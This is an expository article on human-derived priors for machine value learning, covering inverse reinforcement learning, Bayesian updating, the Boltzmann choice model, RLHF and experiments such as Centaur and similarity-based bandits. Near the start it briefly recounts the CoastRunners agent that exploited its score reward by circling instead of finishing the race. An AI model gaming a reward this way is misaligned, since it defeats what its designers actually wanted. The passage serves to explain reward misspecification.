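# Human-derived priors in machine value learning

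## What a human-derived prior is

Value learning is the attempt to infer from data about people what they want, so that a machine can act on it. The data may be choices, ratings, demonstrations of a task or written text. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that engineers find it very hard to write human values down in a form a computer can use. But data about people never determine on their own what those people value, so a learner has to start with assumptions about which answers are likely. Statisticians call these assumptions a *prior*, meaning the probabilities a learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees the data at hand. A *human-derived prior* takes those probabilities from measurements of people, such as their earlier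 choices, judgements, emotions or writings. It may concern what people value or how they choose. One proposal starts from emotional systems that humans share with other mammals.

### Learning a reward function

A machine needs "what someone wants" in a form it can compute with, usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward functions written by hand easily go wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes an artificial player of the racing game CoastRunners whose designers rewarded it for its score. It went in circles, scored highly and never finished the race. "Reward" is a technical term here and need not match anything a person feels. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*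 (2025) points out that the number a value learner recovers represents the total subjective value of an outcome, which is different from reward in the psychologist's sense.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir use Stuart Russell's 1998 definition, in which the learner is given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of its environment. Too many reward functions fit this evidence, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which described early algorithms for the task. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because no action is worse than another. Ramachandran and Amir give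 a less trivial example, in which an agent keeps taking an action that leads by chance to one of three states. High reward at any one of the three would explain this. They therefore hold a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one.

Chatbots are where most people have met value learning, usually without knowing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the reward signal from the environment with a human overseer, who looked at two short stretches of behaviour and picked the better one. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out three stages:

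1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses.
2. The model generates several responses to a prompt, people rank or compare them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people will prefer.
3. The developers optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it near its earlier state.

In production, developers repeat this loop many times with fresh data. Some leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this method as now a standard alternative for models with public weights. Where there is a reward model, it approximates what the raters preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this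 is not the true reward, which nobody observes.

### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with data. For a candidate reward function r:

P(r | data) = P(data | r) × P(r) / P(data)

P(r) is the prior. P(data | r) is the likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if r were what the person valued. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(data), so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is what the learner should believe after seeing the data. Ramachandran and Amir based inverse reinforcement learning on this rule in 2007, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same quantities. With only two hypotheses, odds are easier to use. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under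 one hypothesis than under the other.

A reward function alone does not yield a likelihood. Someone also has to assume how a person's values produce the choices that others observe, and this assumption is the choice model. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, with random error. For two options A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

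The rationality parameter β measures how reliably people choose the better of two options. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss whatever the rewards, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. If option A is better by one unit of reward, people pick it about 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. At any fixed β above 0, people choose the worse option more often when the two rewards are close than when they are far apart.

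Economists know this formula as the binary logit. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls the Boltzmann model the default account of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, and the reward models in RLHF are based on it. The model also applies to feedback other than comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, including sets the person never sees listed.

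β also governs how much a learner concludes from a single choice. Take two hypotheses, one that A is better by one unit and the other that B is. When the person picks A, the odds on the first hypothesis rise by a factor of exp(β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3. A learner that credits people with more reliability than they have will jump to conclusions, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β does particular harm. In practice, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe, developers typically fix β at one value for all raters and all comparisons. That amounts to treating every human error as random noise.

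### Where human data can enter

Human data can act as a prior over reward functions, over the choice model, or inside a network that has already learned from human text.

The prior over reward functions is the most direct of these. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several: a flat distribution when nothing is known about the rewards, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked one when most states probably matter little, and a two-humped one for tasks with a few goals and many indifferent states. These are guesses based on the structure of a task rather than data about people. A human-derived prior uses other people's choices. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes the standard method, which treats the value of a journey to a traveller as a weighted sum of attributes such as time and cost. A statistician estimates the weights from many earlier travellers. For each new traveller, the learner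 then starts from the average weights, with a spread that reflects how much people differ. Similarly, the system in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) used demonstrations of other tasks to learn which reward functions were plausible, and then needed only a few demonstrations of a new task.

A learner can also be uncertain about how people choose, and put a prior on that. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses hypotheses that each specify what an agent values, what it believes, whether and how steeply it discounts the future, and how noisy its choices are. The learner updates all of these together by Bayes' rule, so its assumptions about choice affect the values it infers. In one case, an agent ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. The learner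 gave a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, with temptation explaining the donuts, and this probability rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choice. A learner whose model left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

Their prior over agents was flat within fixed ranges and was not based on measurements. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) show how a prior could instead be based on psychological findings. They started from BEAST, a model of how people choose between gambles, which includes tendencies such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. They ran it on about 185,000 invented problems, trained a neural network to reproduce its predictions, and then fine-tuned the network on real human choices. The network set new records on two benchmark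 datasets, one of which had only 90 choice problems. This prior helps predict what people will choose but can't be used to judge whether they chose well.

A language model pretrained on human writing already carries a prior, although nobody wrote it down. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work this out for RLHF. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text x, r(x) the reward for that text, and λ the weight of the penalty for straying from π₀. The best possible solution of the training problem is then

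π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Strictly speaking it is a prior over texts. It holds human values only in so far as human writing reflects them, and no one can simply read them off.

To get an explicit prior from such a network, Arcanjo and colleagues describe a traveller to a language model and ask how much that person would pay to save an hour. They convert the answer into weights on time and cost, centre an ordinary prior over the traveller's values on those weights, and update it with the traveller's choices. Across seven datasets, accuracy before the first observed choice was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than with an uninformative prior. On most of the datasets, leaving out all information about the individual user reduced accuracy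 only slightly, so the language model was mostly supplying knowledge of the task.

### Imitation and inductive bias

Learning values with the help of a prior differs from copying behaviour. An imitator learns which action a person takes in each situation and does the same, without estimating why the person chose it. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) separates imitation from inverse reinforcement learning on this basis. The difference matters when circumstances change. For example, one of the datasets that Arcanjo and colleagues use comes from a survey of Swiss travellers about Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. Nobody has ridden the train, so a machine has no past trips on it to copy, but it can predict travellers' choices from an estimate of how they weigh time against money.

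A pretrained language model is an awkward case because it got its knowledge by learning to continue human text, which is imitation. It becomes a prior when someone combines it with further evidence, as in RLHF.

A human-derived prior is also narrower than an *inductive bias*, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980, in words that *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The architecture of a neural network is an inductive bias, and so is a preference for simple hypotheses. Mitchell proved that a learner with no such bias cannot do better than memorising its data, which means that every value learner has one, acknowledged or not. A human-derived prior is the special case whose content concerns values or choice and whose source is a measurement of people. (The word "bias" implies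 no fault here. A cognitive bias is something else, a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard.)

### Soft priors and hard constraints

A soft prior makes some hypotheses less probable than others and can be overturned by enough evidence, whereas a hard constraint gives some hypotheses zero probability. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its designers can multiply the probability of every text containing a curse by zero, and then no reward, however large, can make those texts possible again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues for soft biases over hard ones in machine learning generally, because a learner that prefers some hypotheses to others can keep a wide range of them open and still generalise well. Large networks already seem to have soft inductive biases, which, according to *You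 Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), resemble soft Bayesian priors more than a hard limit on what the network can learn.

The harm from a bad prior can be measured by counting the extra observations a learner needs to overcome it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each observation favours the true hypothesis 2 to 1, which doubles its odds, and that the learner needs odds of 99 to 1 before it acts.

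| Prior | Starting odds on the truth | Observations needed | Odds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 to 1 | 4 | 144 to 1 |
| Even | 1 to 1 | 7 | 128 to 1 |
| Misleading | 1 to 9 | 10 | about 114 to 1 |
| Hard constraint against the truth | 0 | no number suffices | 0 |

The misleading prior requires only three more observations than even odds. Starting odds of a million to one against the truth would still require only 27 observations. But if the prior gives the truth a probability of zero, no number of observations can raise it.

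In practice, some choices point the wrong way. Under the Boltzmann model, people get a choice that carries 2-to-1 evidence right only two times in three, and each wrong choice halves the odds. Getting from even odds to 99 to 1 then takes 21 comparisons on average. All of this assumes that the choice model is right. If it is wrong in a way that makes the observations tend to favour the false hypothesis, collecting more of them makes the inference worse, and a good prior only delays the error.

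A soft prior can also be so narrow that it acts almost like a hard one. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the language model for a plausible range around each of its answers, but the ranges would have needed widening about 16-fold before a user's choices could shift the estimate properly, so they used a fixed, broader spread instead. They then compared the resulting prior with priors fitted to surveys of increasing size. On a score that penalizes confident mistakes, it matched a survey of between 6 and 40 users, depending on the dataset. On plain accuracy, it matched a survey of about six users at most on every dataset but one, so it mainly helps the first people who use a new system.

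## The argument for starting from measured human preferences

A prior that mainly helps a system's first few users may sound like a small prize. The case for human-derived priors is that a learning machine makes most of its mistakes early, when it has seen little evidence, so the first few users are the ones who need protecting. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every value learner needs a prior.
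2. The more accurate the prior, the fewer examples the learner needs.
3. For a machine that acts while it learns, fewer examples mean fewer harmful mistakes.
4. Measurements of people give a more accurate prior than a designer's guess or a neutral starting point.

If all four are true, a machine that has to learn what people value should begin with measurements of people, though the argument doesn't determine which ones. Researchers have tried choices between gambles, similarity judgements and children's stories, and Sarma and Hay proposed starting from emotions.

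### No neutral starting point

Mitchell proved that a learner without any bias can only memorise its data, which nearly settles premise 1. Starting from a flat prior still expresses an opinion, because a prior is flat only relative to a choice of units. Suppose a designer knows only that a traveller would pay somewhere between $1 and $100 to save an hour. If the designer spreads the probability evenly over dollars per hour, the chance that the figure is above $50 is about one half. If the designer spreads it evenly over the reciprocal, hours per dollar, the chance is about 1%, although this prior looks just as neutral.

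However closely a learner watches people, it still needs outside information. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. The act looks the same either way. A learner with earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably picked up the wrong can.

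### What a better prior saves

The calculation that gives the cost of a misleading prior also gives the saving from a good one. If each observation multiplies the odds on the truth by L, a learner that starts at odds O and wants to reach odds T needs n observations, where

n = ln(T/O) / ln(L)

Multiplying O by ten lowers n by ln(10)/ln(L). With 2-to-1 evidence, that is a little over three observations, or about ten on average if one choice in three points the wrong way. The saving doesn't depend on T, and it is the same whether the learner will see twenty choices or twenty million. So premise 2 is true, but the head start it describes is fixed, which helps a lot when examples are scarce or dangerous to collect and very little otherwise.

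This calculation covers two hypotheses about a single question. A good prior can help more when a machine has to judge thousands of different actions, because the prior also encodes which actions are similar, so feedback on one action is evidence about others like it.

### Learning without doing harm

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, illustrate this with a household robot that is scolded for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to conclude that it also shouldn't steal other things or hurt anyone, before it tries either. Whether it draws that conclusion depends on which actions it treats as similar.

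Their experiments use a multi-armed bandit, a standard task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that option. Here the options were actions, and the reward was a noisy version of the chosen action's moral score. The agent received a fixed table of similarities between all pairs of actions, which it used to apply what it learned about one action to the others. For Gaussian process regression, one of the algorithms they tested, this table is a prior in the strict sense because it specifies which actions probably have similar values before any feedback arrives.

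The first round used 50 invented actions with invented scores. Wynn and colleagues started with a table that matched the scores perfectly, then corrupted it by giving some actions random scores. Over more than 2,300 runs and three learning algorithms, the agent's mean reward rose with the accuracy of its table (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75) and the number of immoral actions fell (−0.70 to −0.80). Agents with accurate tables also converged sooner, after trying fewer different actions, which illustrates premise 2 in a less artificial setting than the odds calculation. Below a certain accuracy, though, an agent with a table did worse than a baseline agent without one. Some human-derived priors could be that inaccurate, so premise 2 doesn't justify using one without checking it.

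For the second round, which used human participants, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for coffee at a café. Two hundred participants rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, with 20 ratings per scale. The agents' similarity tables came from 20 language models, whose agreement with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each agent learned for 1,000 steps on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The researchers measured the mean reward and the number of bad actions, meaning actions that people had rated below 50. These measures show how safely the agent explores in the learning phase and how well it generalises in the later phase.

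The table gives each measure's correlation with how human-like the agent's similarities were. A positive correlation for reward and a negative one for bad actions would support premise 3.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
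| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, human-like similarities helped with nine of the ten values. The exception was difficulty, for which Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit. They suspect that how hard an action is depends too much on who is doing it.

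Premise 3 is about the learning phase, where the results are weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the agents with more human-like similarities took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just under 50 and far fewer rated near 0. That fits with their higher mean reward, and most people would prefer a robot that is often slightly rude to one that occasionally commits robbery. Premise 3 therefore holds for the severity of mistakes but not reliably for their number.

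A control experiment shows why the similarities should come from humans. Wynn and colleagues gave some agents a table based on the length of each description in characters. When the reward was morality, these agents took 594 bad actions in 1,000 steps, against 38 for agents with the human similarities. When the reward was length, the agents with the length table did better, taking 31 bad actions against 72. So human similarities help agents learn human judgements, but they don't help with learning in general.

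Wynn and colleagues also tried nine chat models directly, letting each read the rewards so far and choose the next action. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average over the whole learning phase. Their developers had already trained them extensively on human preferences, which gave them a strong human-derived prior. This made the task too easy to show much, and the models' rewards correlated only weakly (0.10) with how human-like their similarities were.

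Premise 3 also holds only if the machine acts in the world while it is still learning. A reward model that learns from stored comparisons hurts nobody when it guesses wrong during training, so using fewer examples saves only the raters' time. In these experiments, "harmful" means that a small group of American internet users disapproved.

### Stories as a prior over actions

Ratings are expensive to collect, but people have already written down many of their culture's judgements in children's stories. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took their prior from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which two boys face the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so every panel is already labelled. The researchers collected 1,387 sentences, replaced the boys' names with pronouns and trained several networks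 on half of them to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The best was BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. It classified 91% of the other half correctly, up from 61% before training on the comic.

Twenty people who did the same task agreed with *Goofus & Gallant* only 82% of the time. The network matched the comic's standards more closely than they did. A prior learned from a source like this reflects people in general only as far as the source does.

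To be useful as a prior, the network has to work in other situations. Frazier and colleagues tested it on plot points from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and on plot summaries of science fiction films and series. With no further training, BERT labelled 74% of the *Plotto* items correctly. The published precision and recall imply that about 74% of the items had the same label, so always giving the more common answer would have scored as well. BERT's answers did have a correlation of 0.34 with the labels, whereas constant answers would have had none. On science fiction, another network, XLNet, reached 73%, compared with about 63% for always giving the more common answer. After some training on labelled examples of the new material, the best scores rose to 84% on *Plotto* and 87% on science fiction.

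These tests left out the hard cases, because the researchers discarded items on which the human labellers disagreed. The researchers also did not compare their networks with one trained on the new labels alone, so the results don't show how many labels the comic saved. Frazier and colleagues propose that such a prior would make it easier for a machine to learn good behaviour from demonstrations. This is plausible, but they tested only networks that sort sentences, not a machine that acts.

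### Do measurements beat guesses?

The best-controlled evidence on premise 4 comes from choices between gambles, where researchers can count exactly how much human data a network was trained on. Bourgin and colleagues pretrained a network on the predictions of the psychological model BEAST. They measured error as the squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people who picked a gamble. On the smaller of two benchmarks, an ordinary network without this pretraining had an error of 0.0739, the best earlier method had 0.0070, and the pretrained network had 0.0053. On the larger benchmark, the pretrained network had an error of 0.0048, 16% below the competition winner's 0.0057.

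Both benchmarks are tiny, so Bourgin and colleagues collected a much larger dataset of 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. They kept a fifth of it for testing and trained networks with and without the prior on increasingly large shares of the rest.

| Share of training data | Problems (approx.) | Reduction in error from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
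| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With about a hundred problems, the prior cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016, which corresponds to missing the true share by about 13 percentage points instead of 20. With the full training data, the two networks had almost the same error, 0.00945 and 0.00947, though the prior still made training faster. The prior again acts as a fixed head start, so premise 4 matters only while data about the people or the situation in question are scarce. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) attributes this to a familiar trade-off: built-in assumptions protect a learner from being misled by a small sample but hinder it when the sample is large. It reports that when Peterson and colleagues used the whole of the large dataset, a network without psychological assumptions predicted choices better than every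 existing theory, but a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with far less data.

Bourgin and colleagues compared a network that had the prior with one that started from random weights, so their experiment supports the claim that a prior from psychology works better than a neutral start. It doesn't compare a prior based on measurements with one based on a designer's guess. Psychologists designed BEAST, though with a great many experiments in mind, and Bourgin and colleagues leave open whether a much simpler theory would have worked as well. The data also come from particular groups. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* points out that the older benchmark used 446 participants in laboratories at two Israeli universities, while the large dataset came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

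A prior can also be built without using human choices. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent thousands of everyday problems with correct answers, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and trained a network to solve them. The network predicted how people behaved across 15 experiments better than several established psychological models. In one task, participants drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. The network's error in predicting their curves beyond the range of the data was about half that of a model with a hand-made prior (0.022 against 0.042). If people's expectations are adapted to the world they live in, measuring that world may work as well as measuring people. The method still depends on people indirectly, because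 the language model learned what everyday problems look like from human writing.

Datasets of human choices have since grown much larger. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, assembled over 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, all rewritten as plain text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on this data and called the result Centaur. For participants it had not seen, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% (geometric mean) to the choices they actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

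It also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a game with three options to explore, when the closest games in training had two. Another used questions from the American law school admission test, which resembled nothing in the training data, and its typical probability was 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. The comparison that bears on premise 4 is the one with Llama. Both models were trained on vast amounts of human writing, and adding measurements of what people do improved the predictions. The comparison with the specialised models shows less, because Binz and colleagues fitted those to the same participants, so it compares a very large model with small ones. Binz and colleagues warn that their data still lean heavily towards rich Western countries.

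Centaur's scores depend on a favourable set-up, in which the model sees everything a participant has done so far and predicts only the next choice. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a simple example to explain why this can mislead. In a game with two slot machines, one pays out more often until the odds switch halfway through. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice gets nearly every trial right, but when it plays the game by itself, it never switches machines.

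They let Centaur play that game, feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs it never switched machines after the odds had changed, and plain Llama reproduced the switch better, even though it was worse at predicting the next choice. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had found that in the same game Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored in a similar way. The two groups measured different things, and players with similar totals can still choose differently from turn to turn. A value learner needs the turn-by-turn pattern to predict what someone would do over a whole sequence of choices.

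### Predicting a choice and knowing a value

The evidence on premise 4 so far concerns predictions of what people choose. The argument requires a prior that is accurate about what people value, which can differ from what they choose.

BEAST shows this most clearly because it has people's errors built in. One is the tendency to treat all outcomes of a gamble as equally likely. For example, a gamble in the experiment by Bourgin and colleagues pays 1 with probability 0.6, 44 with probability 0.1, 48 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.2. On average it pays 19.8, but someone who ignores the probabilities sees four outcomes with an average of 35.75. If the alternative is a certain 25, many people with this tendency will take the gamble. A model that includes the tendency will correctly predict their choice, so it scores well by reproducing their mistake. If a learner then interprets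 the choice using the ordinary Boltzmann model, it will infer that these people like risk, when they only misjudged the odds.

Models of human choice include people's errors by design, which is right for psychology because a model that left them out would describe human choice badly. But a model's accuracy in predicting choices does not show that it has captured human values. Its prediction error can be equally low whether it identifies people's values and mistakes correctly or confuses the two.

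A study within the Centaur paper raises the same problem, though its participants made no obvious mistake. They saw ratings of two products from four experts, some more reliable than others, and said which product they preferred. The textbook strategy is to weight each rating by the expert's reliability. Binz and colleagues found that people instead blended two shortcuts, counting the favourable ratings and following the most reliable expert, and that Centaur predicted this well. The shortcuts may be errors or a sensible way to save effort on a dull task, but Centaur's score would be the same in either case.

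Psychologists have made a similar complaint about Centaur on other grounds. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur proposes no mechanisms, so it is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behaviour indicates a shared way of thinking, and calls for carefully examining what such a model was trained on. Both arguments concern how people think. Inferring values from behaviour requires understanding that and also judging which parts of people's thinking serve their aims and which get in the way.

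So the four premises support less than they first seem to. A prior taken from measured choices should help a learner predict people sooner. Whether it also helps the learner find out sooner what people value depends on which choices were mistakes, and the measurements don't include that. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the gap between predicting people and learning their values is smaller because participants rated actions for morality or fairness directly, so nobody had to infer this from behaviour. But people can get ratings wrong too.

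### Values that explain other values

Most of what people care about never appears in any dataset. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so no record of his behaviour contains this preference, but anyone would guess it. He calls the difficulty of inferring such values from the few that people display the *value generalization problem*. It gets worse as machines become more capable, because they can create more unprecedented situations.

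Statistics solve the problem in some areas. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band they have never heard, because millions of other people have heard it. This method doesn't work for a new technology or a new kind of disaster, because nobody has experienced it yet.

He proposes that human values have a rational structure, and that a learner should assume this from the start. People want many things as means to things they want more fundamentally. For example, he is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and the cousin presumably values his health. He infers this preference from another value, without observing the cousin's behaviour.

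In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its impact on every other outcome x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x. The probabilities come from the person's own beliefs, so that the learner models the world as the person sees it. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and thinks a flu vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −10 without the vaccination and −4 with it, so the vaccination is worth +6 to her, even if she doesn't value the injection itself. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccination would be worth 0 to her.

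A learner can also use the same structure in reverse, to infer goals from actions. If it sees Miriam get vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu and would probably welcome other ways of avoiding it. A standard inverse reinforcement learner, which only assigns numbers to outcomes, might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding and learn nothing about her attitude to flu. De Font-Reaulx attributes this to the standard mathematics. A utility function can represent how much someone values each of two things, but not that they value one *because of* the other.

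This adds to the case for a prior, because where there are no examples, the learner has nothing else to go on. It also generalises differently from the similarity tables. A vaccination is similar to other injections, but its value comes from its connection with flu, which it doesn't resemble.

De Font-Reaulx argues for the idea without testing it, and he knows of no learning algorithm that includes such a hierarchy of values. The idea also shifts part of the problem from learning what Miriam wants to learning what she believes. The hierarchy can't be used to infer her most basic values, because nothing deeper explains them. It also assumes that people's values follow from their beliefs and deeper aims, but some of the habits psychologists have documented are failures to draw such conclusions. Still, it is hard to see what else a learner could use in cases such as an unprecedented catastrophe,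 and the inference looks safe there because nearly everything people are known to care about would suffer.

### Moral change

Moral standards change, and a machine with a prior fitted to today's values may hold back better ones. *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip about manners, has appeared since 1940, but Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 onwards because social conventions had changed so much. They also removed overtly racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which reduced it from 1,462 plot points to 900. The same classifier built in 1950 would have learned the manners of 1950, and the person choosing the material would have seen little reason to leave anything out. Frazier and colleagues could filter older material because they knew how opinion had changed since, but nobody can filter today's material that way without knowing how opinion will change.

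The usual reply, which Frazier and colleagues also rely on, is that a soft prior can be revised. They consider someone who swaps the labels and trains a network to approve of everything Goofus does, and they suggest that further demonstrations of good behaviour could correct a learner with this prior before the learner settles. The arithmetic supports this, since clear evidence soon outweighs even a very bad soft prior.

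The reply works well when people have already changed their minds. Their ratings and choices change too, and the machine follows after a delay, which is short unless the prior is very narrow. The reply doesn't work when most people are still wrong, because the evidence meant to correct the prior comes from the same people, and more ratings make the learner more confident in the mistake. A learner with a flat prior would reach the same conclusion after a few more examples, so giving up the human-derived prior wouldn't fix the problem. The objection applies to learning values from current opinion, with or without a human-derived prior.

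The way learners handle disagreement makes this worse. Moral change usually begins with a minority, and under the Boltzmann model a small minority looks like noise. If 5% of raters condemn a practice that everyone else accepts, a learner that assumes β = 3 and a gap of one unit of reward can attribute all of their judgments to random error, which it expects at about that rate.

Moral change may be easier for a machine to follow when it comes from correcting a factual mistake. People sometimes accept a practice because they are mistaken about its effects, and a learner of the kind de Font-Reaulx describes would have recorded that reason along with the preference. Once it had better information about the effects, it could work out what people would want if they had the same information, without waiting for their ratings to change. That doesn't settle whether it should act on the conclusion.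 De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help a man get cigarettes if he smokes because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health. When the change is in what people value for its own sake, a machine that learns from them can't change before they do.

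## Emotion and evolution as sources of a prior

Manners like those in *Goofus & Gallant* can go out of date within a few decades. Fear and attachment to one's children are far older and change much more slowly, so they might be a more stable starting point. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes starting a value learner from such emotions. Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The learner would begin with the mammalian part and work out the rest by observing people.

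Sarma and Hay stress that mammalian values aren't the same as human values. Much of what people call their values comes from human intelligence working on old emotions over a long history. A child learns a culture's food rituals without living through the history behind them, and a machine might do the same. Sarma and Hay imagine a machine that starts with mammalian values, studies the world's literature, cinema and news, and gradually learns the finer points of human society. They expect this starting point, like other good priors, to let the machine learn from fewer examples.

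### Seven emotional systems

Sarma and Hay take their list of mammalian values from affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion, which Jaak Panksepp helped to establish. Panksepp and Lucy Biven describe seven emotional systems, which they place mainly in regions beneath the cortex that humans share with other mammals. Sarma and Hay don't turn these systems into probabilities, but the right-hand column below gives the kind of assumption each one suggests.

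| System | What it does in mammals | What a learner might assume about people |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and the search for food or safety, and enables the other systems | They like to explore and find things out |
| Rage | Drives an animal to attack a specific threat | They fight back when threatened |
| Fear | Creates an unpleasant state, at first with freezing, later often with flight | They avoid danger and dislike being afraid |
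| Lust | Leads to courtship and reproduction | They want sexual partners |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones | They will give things up to protect those they love |
| Panic/grief | Causes pain at separation, which drives animals to seek company | Losing a companion hurts them |
| Play | Helps young animals to bond and learn skills | They value fun and friendship |

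Sarma and Hay show why a machine needs to know such things by describing a household robot that prepares meals. The robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't recognise what the animal means to the family, so it cooks the pet. Watching the family feed their cat every day might not prevent this, because people also feed animals they intend to eat. A robot that expects people to form attachments and to grieve would at least consider that the cat might be a companion.

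The seven systems don't specify which animals are companions. Sarma and Hay point out that the line between pets and food is far from obvious, and on a farm one animal can be both. The robot would have to learn this from the surrounding culture, along with most of what it needs to know about property, promises and privacy. The list also doesn't specify how people trade one system off against another, such as how much fear a person would accept for an hour of play.

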